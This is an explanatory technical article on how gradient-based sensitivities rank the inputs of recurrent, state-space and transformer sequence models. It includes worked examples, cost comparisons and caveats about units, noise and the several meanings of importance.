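# Ranking the inputs of deep sequential models by back-propagated gradients

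## Deep sequential models and the question of which inputs matter

A deep sequential model is a neural network that computes a prediction from an ordered series of measurements. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020), a review of ways to explain such models, lists text, stock prices and patients' vital signs as typical inputs. A grid operator might use one to forecast the next hour's electricity demand from the last 24 hourly readings each of temperature, humidity and load. The operator can check the forecast an hour later, but it is much harder to tell which of the 72 readings the forecast depended on.

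One way to rank the readings is by the size of the forecast's derivative with respect to each one. Back-propagation, the procedure that trains the network, can also compute these derivatives. This takes little computing time and needs only the trained model and some data. The ranking's meaning is less obvious, because people who ask which inputs "matter" may have quite different things in mind.

### Notation

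An input variable is a measured quantity, such as temperature. The model has $p$ input variables, so at time step $t$ it receives a vector $x_t$ of $p$ numbers. An input cell $x_{t,j}$ is the value of variable $j$ at step $t$. The last step is $T$, and the prediction of interest is usually $y_T$.

The rest of the notation comes from Pascanu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2013), in *How to Construct Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a vector that summarises the inputs so far, and updates it at each step:

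$$h_t = f_h(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f_o(h_t).$$

Here $f_h$ is the state-transition function and $f_o$ the output function. The state starts at $h_0 = 0$. In the conventional version both functions are simple:

$$h_t = \phi_h(W^\top h_{t-1} + U^\top x_t), \qquad y_t = \phi_o(V^\top h_t).$$

Training sets the weight matrices $W$, $U$ and $V$, which are the same at every time step. The function $\phi_h$ is typically a squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which acts on each component separately and flattens out for large positive or negative values.

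A network like this is already deep in one sense, since $x_1$ passes through $T$ applications of $f_h$ on its way to $y_T$. Within a single time step, though, it is shallow: one matrix multiplication and one squashing. The usual remedy is to stack layers, so that each layer's states become the inputs of the layer above:

$$h_t^{(l)} = f_h^{(l)}\big(h_t^{(l-1)}, h_{t-1}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(0)} = x_t, \qquad y_t = f_o\big(h_t^{(L)}\big).$$

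The superscript $l$ runs from 1 to $L$, the number of layers. *Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives one to eight layers as the common range. Stacking layers is meant to encourage them to work at different timescales. Pascanu and colleagues also tried putting extra layers inside $f_h$ or $f_o$. Extra layers inside $f_h$ have the drawback of lengthening the path that a derivative must travel back through time.

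### Four families of model

The models just described are recurrent networks in the narrow sense. Everything the model retains about the past has to fit into $h_t$, and each update overwrites some of it.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds control over that overwriting. Each of its units has an internal state and three gates, which are multipliers that the network recomputes at every step. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)*, the input gate determines whether a new input affects the internal state, the forget gate determines whether the state drops to zero, and the output gate determines whether the state affects the unit's output. The notation still works if $h_t$ stands for the internal state and the output together.

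State-space models also evolve a hidden state as each input arrives and then read it out, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Their update is linear in the state. For a single channel of numbers, *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) gives the general form as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t.$$

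The earlier model S4 uses the same matrices at every step, while Mamba's transitions depend on the input. *MesaNet* (2025) describes this difference. Within a single S4 layer, the derivative of a later output with respect to an early input is therefore the same for any data, whereas in Mamba it varies from one sequence to the next.

Transformers use attention instead of a state-transition function. To produce its vector for position $t$, a layer computes weights that add up to one and takes a weighted sum of vectors from the layer below. The sum covers every position up to $t$ or, in some models, the whole sequence. An early input can therefore reach the output without passing through every step in between. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits transformers with easing the trouble that recurrent networks have with long-range dependence. The symbol $h_t^{(l)}$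 can still denote the vector at position $t$ in layer $l$.

Shickel and Rashidi describe attention as perhaps the most widespread form of interpretability for sequences. However, an attention weight normally belongs to a whole time step, so it cannot separate the temperature at 3 p.m. from the humidity at 3 p.m. The derivative of the output with respect to each input can. This derivative exists for all four families, because back-propagation can train a model only if its output is differentiable (at least almost everywhere).

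### What a derivative measures, and why anyone needs one

A derivative is a rate of change. Dive into Deep Learning's *Calculus* uses the example $f(x) = 3x^2 - 4x$ at $x = 1$. The ratio of the change in $f(x)$ to the change in $x$ is 2.3 when $x$ increases by 0.1, and 2.03 when it increases by 0.01. As the step shrinks, the ratio approaches 2, which is the derivative at $x = 1$. For a function of many inputs, a partial derivative is the rate of change when one input varies and the others stay fixed.

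The sensitivity of the prediction to an input cell is the partial derivative

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_{t,j}},$$

evaluated at one particular input sequence. If the forecast's sensitivity to the 3 p.m. temperature is 2 megawatts per degree, then raising that reading by a tenth of a degree raises the forecast by about 0.2 megawatts. The readings for 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. stay exactly where they were, which real temperatures would be unlikely to do. And the figure holds only near the current input, since a nonlinear model can have a different slope elsewhere.

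It is hard to tell which inputs matter by reading a trained network's weights, because there are too many of them and they interact. Researchers call these networks black boxes for this reason, although anyone who has the model can print every number in it. One of the conventional recurrent networks that Pascanu and colleagues trained on folk tunes, small by later standards, had about 465,000 parameters. Each one affects the output through products with other weights and through squashing functions whose slopes depend on the current input. Shickel and Rashidi remark that these layered nonlinearities are also why the models predict so well, so a designer who removes them to make a model readable cannot expect to keep its accuracy.

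The law sometimes requires an explanation. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of credit scoring, where the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain why they turn an applicant down.

### Three meanings of "importance"

The importance of an input can mean the output's sensitivity to it, which is how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input. It can also mean the input's contribution, which is how much of a particular output the input accounts for and only makes sense relative to some reference input. Or it can mean how much worse the model's predictions would be without the input.

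The answers can disagree even in a simple model. For $y = 5u + v$ and a sample with $u = 0.2$ and $v = 10$, the sensitivities are 5 and 1, so $u$ ranks first. Measured against a reference of $u = v = 0$, however, $u$ contributes 1 unit of the output and $v$ contributes 10, so $v$ ranks first. If the dataset also contains $w$, a near-copy of $v$ to which the model gives zero weight, a model retrained without $v$ can use $w$ and predict about as well as before. Retraining without $u$ reduces accuracy, so $u$ ranks first again by this measure, but because no other input can replace it, not because its coefficient is 5.

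Loss of accuracy also differs from sensitivity and contribution because measuring it requires the true outcomes, while the other two describe the model alone. So a network that has fitted noise in some input can be very sensitive to that input and yet lose no accuracy when it is removed.

Alex Graves uses derivatives throughout *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* to study how recurrent networks use context, but he warns that sensitivity can be very large for an input that carries no useful information. This can happen when an input never changes, such as a corner pixel in images that all have the same background or the first moment of recordings that always begin in silence, because training never exposes the network to a change there. Graves found a milder version of the problem in a handwriting recogniser that read the horizontal and vertical position of a pen.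 The derivatives were larger for the horizontal coordinate because it had the smaller normalised variance, and Graves cautioned against concluding that the network made more use of it.

Units cause a related problem. Converting a temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit and adjusting the model to match shrinks every sensitivity to temperature by a factor of 1.8 but leaves the predictions unchanged. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), a paper on a software package for derivative analysis, therefore advises normalising the inputs first. This solves the problem of units but not that of the corner pixel.

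The same paper lists ten methods for studying how a network uses its inputs, without separating these meanings. The partial-derivative method measures sensitivity. Stepwise elimination measures loss of accuracy by removing one input after another, rebuilding the network each time, and tracking the error. Adding random noise to an input and tracking the error measures the same thing with less computation. For contribution, one has to look outside that paper. Shickel and Rashidi describe multiplying each derivative by the value of its input, which gives exactly the 1 and the 10 in the example above.

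Researchers also switch between the meanings. Horel and colleagues average squared sensitivities over a dataset and write that the result serves to "rank the features by predictive power as learned by the model". Predictive power depends on accuracy, and a derivative of the output contains no information about the error. Ranking by sensitivity may well give the same order as ranking by predictive power in practice, but researchers have to check this case by case.

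### What to rank, and over which data

The demand example has 72 input cells and three input variables. A ranking of cells might put the load one hour ago first and the temperature at noon second. A ranking of variables has to combine each variable's 24 sensitivities into one number, and the method used can determine the order. If humidity has one very large sensitivity and 23 tiny ones, while temperature has 24 moderate ones, humidity ranks above temperature by the maximum but may rank below it by the sum. Sensitivities can also be combined across variables to rank the time steps.

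Rankings also differ in the data they cover. A local ranking orders the inputs for one prediction, such as one applicant's refusal, while a global ranking covers a whole dataset and describes the model's general behavior. Horel and colleagues count it as an advantage of derivatives that they yield both. The sensitivities at one observation give the local ranking, and averaging their squares over the training samples gives the global one. A lender who has to justify a refusal needs the local ranking, because an input that hardly matters on average may have decided that case.

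### From pruning networks to saliency maps

Early work studied small feedforward networks, which take one input vector and have no time dimension, and aimed mostly to discard inputs. Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete described such a procedure in a paper that accompanies a progress report on semiconductor manufacturing, Zurada (1994), *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They differentiated each output with respect to each input, averaged over the training set, sorted the inputs and looked for the largest gap in the sorted list. If the gap was wide enough, all the inputs below it could be removed.

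Their first test used 81 artificial samples with four inputs, one of which affected neither of the two outputs. The researchers identified that input from the derivatives. A new network without it reached the same error, 0.001, in fewer training cycles. When they instead deleted an input that did matter, the error stayed at about 0.25.

The second test was harder, with 20 inputs and noisy data. Seven inputs were related to the outputs, but the researchers had made the influence of two of them very small. Those two ranked below some inputs that had no relation to the outputs. Zurada and the co-authors considered inputs this weak dispensable at the error level they had set. That is reasonable if the aim is a smaller network, but the lower part of such a ranking can mislead someone who wants to know which inputs drive a process.

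Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek (1995), in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, used derivatives to rank networks rather than inputs, although later authors, including Pizarroso and colleagues, cite the paper as a source of the partial-derivative method. The team trained the same architecture 50 times from random starting weights, stopped each run at the same training error, and tested whether the less sensitive networks did better on new data. They did for a sine curve with added noise, where the summed squared gradient correlated with validation error at 0.87. Without the noise, the correlation was only 0.09.

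In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso and colleagues write that a network's derivatives will be the same regardless of how it was trained or structured, as long as it predicts precisely enough. The 50 networks all fitted their training data to the same threshold, yet their gradients differed enough to predict which ones would do worse. So a good fit to the training data does not determine the derivatives, and two equally well-fitted models may rank the same inputs differently.

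The local version of the idea became famous through image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and differentiated the score of one class with respect to every pixel of one photograph. The resulting saliency map shows which pixels would change the score most if adjusted slightly, and computing it takes a single backward pass. The paper credits Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique for other classifiers.

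Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects in an international competition, without training the network on object positions. The method missed in 46.4 per cent of cases, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which did train on positions. So the large derivatives fell on or near the object fairly often. The method's accuracy was partly due to a colour-segmentation step, which they added because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

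Graves's book had already extended derivatives to sequences with the "sequential Jacobian", which contains the derivatives of every output at every time step with respect to every input at every time step. A slice through it shows how far back the influence on one output reaches. Shickel and Rashidi review later work that computed gradient saliency for DNA sequences and time series, but they observe that most interpretability research had focused on images. Horel and colleagues proposed two measures for recurrent networks, one scoring each variable and the other each time lag. Both experiments in their paper use ordinary feedforward networks, so they don't test the recurrent formulas.

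## Computing input sensitivities by back-propagation through time and layers

In a recurrent network, an early input reaches the output through every later hidden state. If the network has several layers, the input's effect can also move up a layer at any step along the way. The chain rule gives the output's sensitivity to the input by multiplying the derivatives along each route from input to output and adding the products. Back-propagation computes the same sum in an order that takes fewer operations.

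### The product of Jacobians

With a single recurrent layer there is only one route. The input $x_t$ affects $h_t$, which affects $h_{t+1}$, and so on up to $h_T$, from which the output function computes $y_T$. Each link in this chain has a Jacobian, a matrix that contains the partial derivative of every component of one vector with respect to every component of another. The sensitivities at step $t$ are the product of these matrices:

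$$\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

For a scalar output, the result is a row of $p$ numbers, one for each input cell at step $t$. In the conventional network of Pascanu and colleagues, each middle factor equals $D_i W^\top$, where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\phi_h$ at step $i$. Because of these slopes, the sensitivity to the 3 p.m. temperature can differ from one day to another. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) explain in *Recurrent neural networks* that a long product of such matrices tends to shrink towards zero or blow up.

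Stacking adds a second direction, so each state $h_t^{(l)}$ has two Jacobians:

$$J_t^{(l)} = \frac{\partial f_h^{(l)}}{\partial h_{t-1}^{(l)}}, \qquad K_t^{(l)} = \frac{\partial f_h^{(l)}}{\partial h_t^{(l-1)}}.$$

A factor $J$ takes the derivative across one time step, and a factor $K$ takes it across one layer. A route from $x_t$ to $y_T$ enters the first layer at step $t$, makes $T-t$ moves through time and $L-1$ moves up the stack, in any order, and leaves from the top layer at step $T$. The sensitivity is the sum over all the routes:

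$$\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{\text{routes}} \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial h_T^{(L)}} \Big(\text{product of the } J\text{s and } K\text{s along the route}\Big) K_t^{(1)}.$$

The number of routes is the binomial coefficient $\binom{T-t+L-1}{L-1}$. With two layers and an input 23 steps before the output, there are 24 routes, but with eight layers and 99 steps there are about 24 billion. Each route links whole vectors, and there are far more routes between individual units.

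*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) credits the general sum-over-paths formula to Bauer (1974). It also reports that Lu and colleagues followed 40,000 paths one at a time in a two-layer LSTM, but that a follow-up study of BERT, a transformer language model, had to use an approximation that might miss the right paths.

### The backward recursion

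Most routes share long stretches, so it is wasteful to follow each one separately. Let $\delta_t^{(l)}$ be the derivative of $y_T$ with respect to the state $h_t^{(l)}$, counting every route from that state to the output. The state has only two immediate successors, the same layer's next state and the current state of the layer above. Its derivative is therefore a sum of two terms:

$$\delta_t^{(l)} = \delta_{t+1}^{(l)}\, J_{t+1}^{(l)} + \delta_t^{(l+1)}\, K_t^{(l+1)}.$$

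At the last time step the first term is zero, and in the top layer the second one is. The whole calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model forward on the input sequence and store the hidden states.
2. Choose one scalar output and set its derivative with respect to itself to 1. This starting value is the seed. The derivative at the top of the last time step is then $\delta_T^{(L)} = \partial f_o / \partial h_T^{(L)}$.
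3. Work back from step $T$ to step 1, and within each step from the top layer to the bottom one, applying the recursion. In this order, both terms on the right are always ready when the recursion needs them.
4. At each time step, multiply $\delta_t^{(1)}$ by $K_t^{(1)}$ to get the sensitivities to $x_t$.

The rule of adding over successors also applies inside the functions. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$. $x_2$ affects the output through the product, with derivative 2, and through the sine, with derivative $-\cos 5 \approx -0.28$. The output's sensitivity to $x_2$ is their sum, about 1.72, and the same backward pass gives 5.5 for $x_1$.

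Training uses almost the same procedure, but it starts from the loss (the measure of error it minimises) and computes derivatives with respect to the weights. It doesn't need derivatives with respect to the network's inputs, so anyone who wants a ranking usually has to request them.

To obtain a slice of the sequential Jacobian, Graves sets the starting terms of all the outputs to zero except for one unit at one time step, which gets its own activation instead of 1. This multiplies all the sensitivities for that prediction by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. In an average over many predictions, however, it would give more weight to those with a high activation. (With a classifier, one also has to choose between starting from a class's raw score and from its probability.)

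### A two-layer example

Consider a model with two input variables, $u$ and $v$, and one unit in each of its two layers:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + u_t + 0.2\,v_t, \qquad g_t = 0.8\,g_{t-1} + h_t, \qquad y_T = g_T.$$

The Jacobians are single numbers: 0.5 for a step through time in the first layer, 0.8 for a step through time in the second, and 1 for the step from the first layer up to the second. The backward pass starts with a derivative of 1 at $g_T$. Each step back through the second layer multiplies it by 0.8, giving 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. In the first layer, the derivative at each step is 0.5 times that layer's derivative one step later, plus the second layer's derivative at the same step. One step before the end this is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.8 = 1.3$, and two steps before the end it is $0.5 \times 1.3 + 0.64 = 1.29$.

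| Lag (steps before the output) | Derivative at $g$ | Sensitivity to $u$ | Sensitivity to $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 1.157 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.988 | 0.198 |

The path formula gives the same numbers. At lag 2, an effect can take three routes. Moving up immediately and then taking two time steps in the second layer contributes $0.8^2 = 0.64$, taking one time step in each layer contributes $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and staying in the first layer until the end contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The total is 1.29.

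The model is most sensitive to the input at lag 1, one step before the output. In either layer alone, sensitivity would peak at lag 0, since the effect of an input on $h$ halves at every step and the effect of $h$ on $g$ falls by a fifth. With two layers, an input at lag 1 reaches the output by two paths, while the latest input has only one. The peak moves to lag 1 only because the combined effect of the two paths, $0.5 + 0.8$, is greater than the sensitivity of 1 at lag 0. With coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4, the sensitivity at lag 1 would be 0.7 and the latest input would rank first.

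Gallicchio (2018), in *Short-term Memory of Deep RNN*, found a similar shift in larger networks. He stacked ten layers of 100 units each, left the recurrent weights at their random initial values, and measured how well a linear readout of each layer could reconstruct past inputs. The first layer retained almost nothing beyond 30 steps, while the tenth still retained something after 60, and its reconstruction peaked at a longer delay. This held as long as the recurrent weights were small enough to keep the network out of a chaotic regime. Reconstruction accuracy and the size of a layer's derivative with respect to an input are different measures, but both depend on how long the input's effect persists in the states.

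$u$ ranks above $v$, with five times the sensitivity at every lag, because both enter through the same unit. In a ranking of input cells, however, some values of $v$ rank above some values of $u$. The most influential value of $v$, at lag 1, ranks below every value of $u$ from lag 0 to lag 10 but above the value of $u$ at lag 11, whose sensitivity is about 0.23.

### What the calculation costs

The backward pass goes through each link of the computation once, so the number of operations depends on the size of the model and the length of the sequence, not on how many inputs one wants to rank. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, computing the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs takes less than six times as many operations as the function itself, and typically two to three times. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation*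 (2018) gives an upper limit of four times. The grid operator can therefore get the sensitivities to all 72 readings with about as much computation as a few forecasts.

An alternative to back-propagation is finite differences, which involves changing one reading slightly, running the model again, and dividing the change in the forecast by the change in the reading. For 72 readings this takes 72 extra runs. Moving each reading both up and down is more accurate but takes 144. A model with 50 variables and 1,000 time steps would need at least 50,000 extra runs. The result is also only approximate, because a large step introduces error from the function's curvature and a very small one introduces rounding error.

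Finite differences are still a good way to check the code. Graves recommends the two-sided version for testing weight derivatives, using the smallest network of the given type, and found that a step of $10^{-5}$ generally worked best. The same test works for inputs, and it can catch a gradient that omits some recurrent connections. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount in *LSTM* that the original training method for LSTMs passed derivatives back through time only along the internal state and cut off the other recurrent connections. Such a truncated gradient can train a network, but it isn't the full sensitivity, so a ranking based on it would miss some of the paths by which inputs affect the output.

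*Analytical Calculation of Partial Derivatives in RNN*, a degree thesis by Ortiz González, uses a different check. Ortiz González derived the Jacobian product for a network with one recurrent layer, then trained a 20-unit network to reproduce $y_t = x_{1,t}^2 + x_{2,t-1} - x_{3,t-2}$ and compared the average sensitivities with the derivatives of this formula. For $x_{2,t-1}$ and $x_{3,t-2}$ they were close to the expected 1 and −1. For $x_{1,t}$, Ortiz González reports a mean of about 2 and a standard deviation of about 1, and counts this as agreement. But the derivative is $2x_{1,t}$, and the inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the mean should be about 0 and the standard deviation about 2, and only the two constant derivatives clearly passed. A mismatch in this test is also hard to interpret, because it could come from an error in the code or from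 a network that has not learned the formula well. Finite differences avoid this ambiguity because they check the gradients against the network's own outputs.

Back-propagation needs more memory than finite differences. The backward pass uses values from the forward pass, so memory use grows with the length of the sequence. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the usual remedy as checkpointing, in which the program stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them.

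Each backward pass gives the sensitivities of only one output, so a model that forecasts each of the next 24 hours needs 24 passes. Forward-mode differentiation instead computes derivatives alongside the forward computation, one input at a time. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) notes that it needs almost no additional memory, but its running time grows with the number of inputs. The backward method needs fewer passes for 24 outputs and 72 inputs, while the forward method needs fewer when there are more outputs than inputs.

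Each of the 24 outputs needs its own backward pass, because a single pass from all of them gives the derivative of their sum, in which opposite effects cancel. If a higher temperature reading raised the afternoon forecast by 2 megawatts and lowered the night forecast by 2, its sensitivity would appear to be zero. Different samples can share a backward pass if the model processes each sequence independently. One sample's inputs then cannot affect another's output, so a single pass from the sum of one output over the batch gives every sample its correct sensitivities.

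### Gates, state-space layers and attention

The recursion works for any differentiable recurrent model, but the Jacobians differ. In an LSTM the internal state $c_t$ follows

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component, $f_t$ and $i_t$ are the forget and input gates, and $z_t$ is the new content that the gates may let in. The unit's output is $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, with $o_t$ the output gate. The new content and all three gates depend on $x_t$, so the derivative with respect to $x_t$ has four parts. Greff and colleagues write them out. If $\delta c_t$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the internal state, the parts that go through the new content, the input gate and the forget gate are proportional to

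$$\delta c_t \odot i_t \odot g'(\bar z_t), \qquad \delta c_t \odot z_t \odot \sigma'(\bar i_t), \qquad \delta c_t \odot c_{t-1} \odot \sigma'(\bar f_t).$$

Here $g$ and $\sigma$ are the squashing functions for the content and the gates, and a bar marks a value before squashing. The weights from $x_t$ then multiply each part.

The factor $c_{t-1}$ in the last of these means that an input can have a large sensitivity even if none of its own content enters the state. For example, a humidity reading may arrive while the input gate is almost closed, but shift the forget gate and so determine how much of the morning's load the network retains. The derivative assigns this effect to the humidity reading, although the information that reaches the forecast is about load. The direct route back from $c_t$ to $c_{t-1}$ multiplies the derivative by $f_t$. The derivative also follows indirect routes, because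 the previous output feeds into the new content and the gates.

The calculation is much simpler for a linear state-space layer with fixed matrices, where the sensitivity of the output to an input $k$ steps earlier is $C^\top A^k B$. Zucchet and Orvieto point out that the backward pass through such a layer is a linear recurrence with the same coefficients, run in reverse time. The two-layer example above is a model of this kind, so its table holds for every input sequence. Practical models usually have nonlinear functions between the layers, so their overall sensitivities vary with the data.

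For Mamba's input-dependent matrices, *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) gives the formulas: the transition is $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ and the input matrix is $\Delta_t B_t$, where the step size $\Delta_t$ and the vector $B_t$ both depend on $x_t$. An input therefore adds content to the state and also changes how much of the old state survives. A version with a single state shows how much this can matter. Let $A = -1$, $B_t = 1$ and $\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^{x_t})$, so that

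$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t} h_{t-1} + \Delta_t x_t.$$

At $x_t = 0$ and $h_{t-1} = 4$, a small increase in $x_t$ adds content at a rate of 0.693, but it also lengthens the step $\Delta_t$, which erases the old state at a rate of 1. The derivative is therefore $0.693 - 1 = -0.307$. Treating $\Delta_t$ as a constant would give +0.693, which has the opposite sign.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) holds the input-dependent matrices fixed during the backward pass, because the extra terms they produce would prevent the inputs' shares from adding up to the whole output. This is a reasonable way to define a contribution, but the resulting number no longer predicts the effect of a small change in the input. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) instead gives the step size and the matrices shares of their own. On image classifiers, it did better than MambaLRP when the test replaced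 pixels with the mean colour, but the two were about level when the test used blurred pixels. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle how to treat the matrices.

In a transformer, if $h_t$ is the vector that the layer below produces for position $t$, a single attention head computes the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t W_V h_t$ for the last position. The weight $\alpha_t$ depends on the match between a query vector $q$ from the last position and a key vector $W_K h_t$. For an earlier position $t$, the derivative of the head's output $a$ is

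$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial h_t} = \alpha_t\Big[\,W_V + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(W_V h_t - a)\, q^\top W_K\Big],$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vector. The first term is the effect of the content at position $t$, and the second is the effect of changing how much weight that position receives. An attention weight of zero makes both vanish. A large weight, however, does not guarantee a large sensitivity, because $W_V$ may discard the component in question or the two terms may partly cancel.

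The second term can be the more important one. Du and colleagues replaced the sum in back-propagation with a maximum to find the single path with the largest product of derivatives. When they applied this to BERT on a task that requires matching a verb to its subject, most of the gradient from the subject in the last attention layer went through the keys rather than the values. An analysis of the content term alone would have left out the main path.

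### Gradient of the output and gradient of the loss

A backward pass can also start from the loss instead of the output. Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, rank variables this way, using the average squared derivative of the training loss with respect to each input. For a single output and squared error, $L = \tfrac12 (y - \hat y)^2$, where $y$ is the true value and $\hat y$ the prediction. The chain rule then gives

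$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = -(y - \hat y)\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_j}.$$

For one prediction, the loss gradient is the output gradient times the error, so both gradients rank the inputs in the same order unless the error is exactly zero. Over a dataset the rankings can differ, because the loss gradient gives more weight to samples that the model predicts badly. Suppose a model's output gradients are 3 for $u$ and 1 for $v$ on one sample, where its error is 0.1, and 1 for $u$ and 2 for $v$ on another, where its error is 1. The average squared output gradient is 5 for $u$ and 2.5 for $v$, but the average squared loss gradient is about 0.55 for $u$ and 2.0 for $v$, which ranks $v$ first. Song and Li show that the two approaches agree in linear regression, where the score is the squared coefficient times the mean squared error. Linear regression is a special case because the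 model's coefficients are the same for every sample.

The main advantage of the loss is that it is always a single number. With several outputs, their derivatives must be combined, and Song and Li consider the usual sum of absolute values problematic when the outputs are class probabilities that add up to one. However, computing the loss requires the true outcomes, and its gradient disappears as the fit improves. If a model fits its training data perfectly, the loss gradient is zero for every input, even when the predictions are highly sensitive to the inputs.

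Song and Li use the ranking to discard variables. Their procedure, SurvNet, adds artificial variables made of reshuffled data, repeatedly removes the lowest-ranking variables and retrains, and stops when the number of surviving artificial variables implies an acceptably low share of false discoveries. In simulations with 784 variables, of which 64 had different means in the two classes, it kept an average of 61.9 of the 64 and 7.4 irrelevant ones. When the 64 differed only in variance, it kept only 23. Song and Li attribute this to the initial network, which classified new samples little better than chance and so could not rank the variables accurately. These networks were all feedforward, and Song and Li think variable selection makes little sense for recurrent networks that process language, because the number of inputs changes with the length of the text. The objection applies to selecting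 individual input cells, but a model of electricity demand has the same three variables however long the sequence is.

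## Ranking inputs for a single prediction

The simplest local ranking sorts the input cells by the size of their sensitivities and ignores the signs. Horel and colleagues square each sensitivity and rescale the results so that they add up to 100. For a prediction $f(x)$ at a particular input $x^0$, the score of input cell $j$ is

$$\lambda_j = 100\cdot\frac{\left(\partial f(x^0)/\partial x_j\right)^2}{\sum_k \left(\partial f(x^0)/\partial x_k\right)^2}.$$

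Absolute values give the same order of cells as squares but different percentages. Sensitivities of 3 and 1 become 90 and 10 per cent with squares, and 75 and 25 per cent with absolute values. The choice can also change the order of whole variables. If temperature has one cell with a sensitivity of 3 and humidity has two cells with a sensitivity of 2 each, temperature ranks first by the sum of squares, 9 to 8, but humidity ranks first by the sum of absolute values, 4 to 3.

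### How far the ranking reaches

Horel and colleagues justify the score with the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the model near $x^0$ by a linear function:

$$f(x) - f(x^0) \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x^0)}{\partial x_j}\,(x_j - x_j^0).$$

Close enough to $x^0$, the sensitivities alone predict how the output will change. If each cell can move by the same small amount $d$, moving cell $j$ changes the output by about $d$ times the size of its sensitivity, so the top-ranked cell can change the output most.

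How small a change must be for the gradient ranking to hold depends on the model's curvature. Take $y = u + 2v^2$ at $v = 0.1$, where the sensitivities are 1 for $u$ and 0.4 for $v$. Raising $u$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output and raising $v$ by 0.1 adds 0.06, which matches the ranking. Raising them by 1 adds 1 and 2.4 respectively, because the order reverses once the increase exceeds 0.3. Finding this limit takes second derivatives or extra runs of the model, since the gradient contains no information about it.

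Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0, z)$. A network that consists only of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, so the expansion is exact within each piece, and the sensitivities jump at the borders between pieces.

### Units

Converting temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every sensitivity to it by 1.8, which can reverse a local ranking. Suppose the demand forecast has a sensitivity of 2 megawatts per degree Celsius to a temperature reading and 1.5 megawatts per percentage point to a humidity reading. Temperature ranks first of the two, with 64 per cent of their total squared sensitivity. In Fahrenheit, the sensitivity to temperature falls to 1.11 megawatts per degree, and humidity ranks first with 65 per cent.

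Normalising the inputs multiplies each sensitivity by a typical change in that input, such as its standard deviation. With standard deviations of 5 degrees Celsius and 8 percentage points, the scores are 10 megawatts for temperature and 12 for humidity, whichever units the inputs use. But if the data cover a whole year and temperature has a standard deviation of 9 degrees Celsius, its score is 18 and it ranks first. The analyst still has to decide how much variation is relevant.

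### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Sensitivities can fluctuate over input changes too small to matter. The function $y = u + 0.01\sin(1000u)$ never differs from $u$ by more than 0.01, yet its derivative swings between −9 and 11. A ranking based on that derivative would depend on differences of a few thousandths in $u$.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found similar behaviour in an image classifier. They moved in a straight line from one photograph to a copy that looks identical to a human. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input $n$ times and average the resulting gradients:

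$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

This average estimates the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at $x$ is the mean of the original model's outputs over noisy copies of $x$. In the sine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is enough to bring the average to almost exactly 1.

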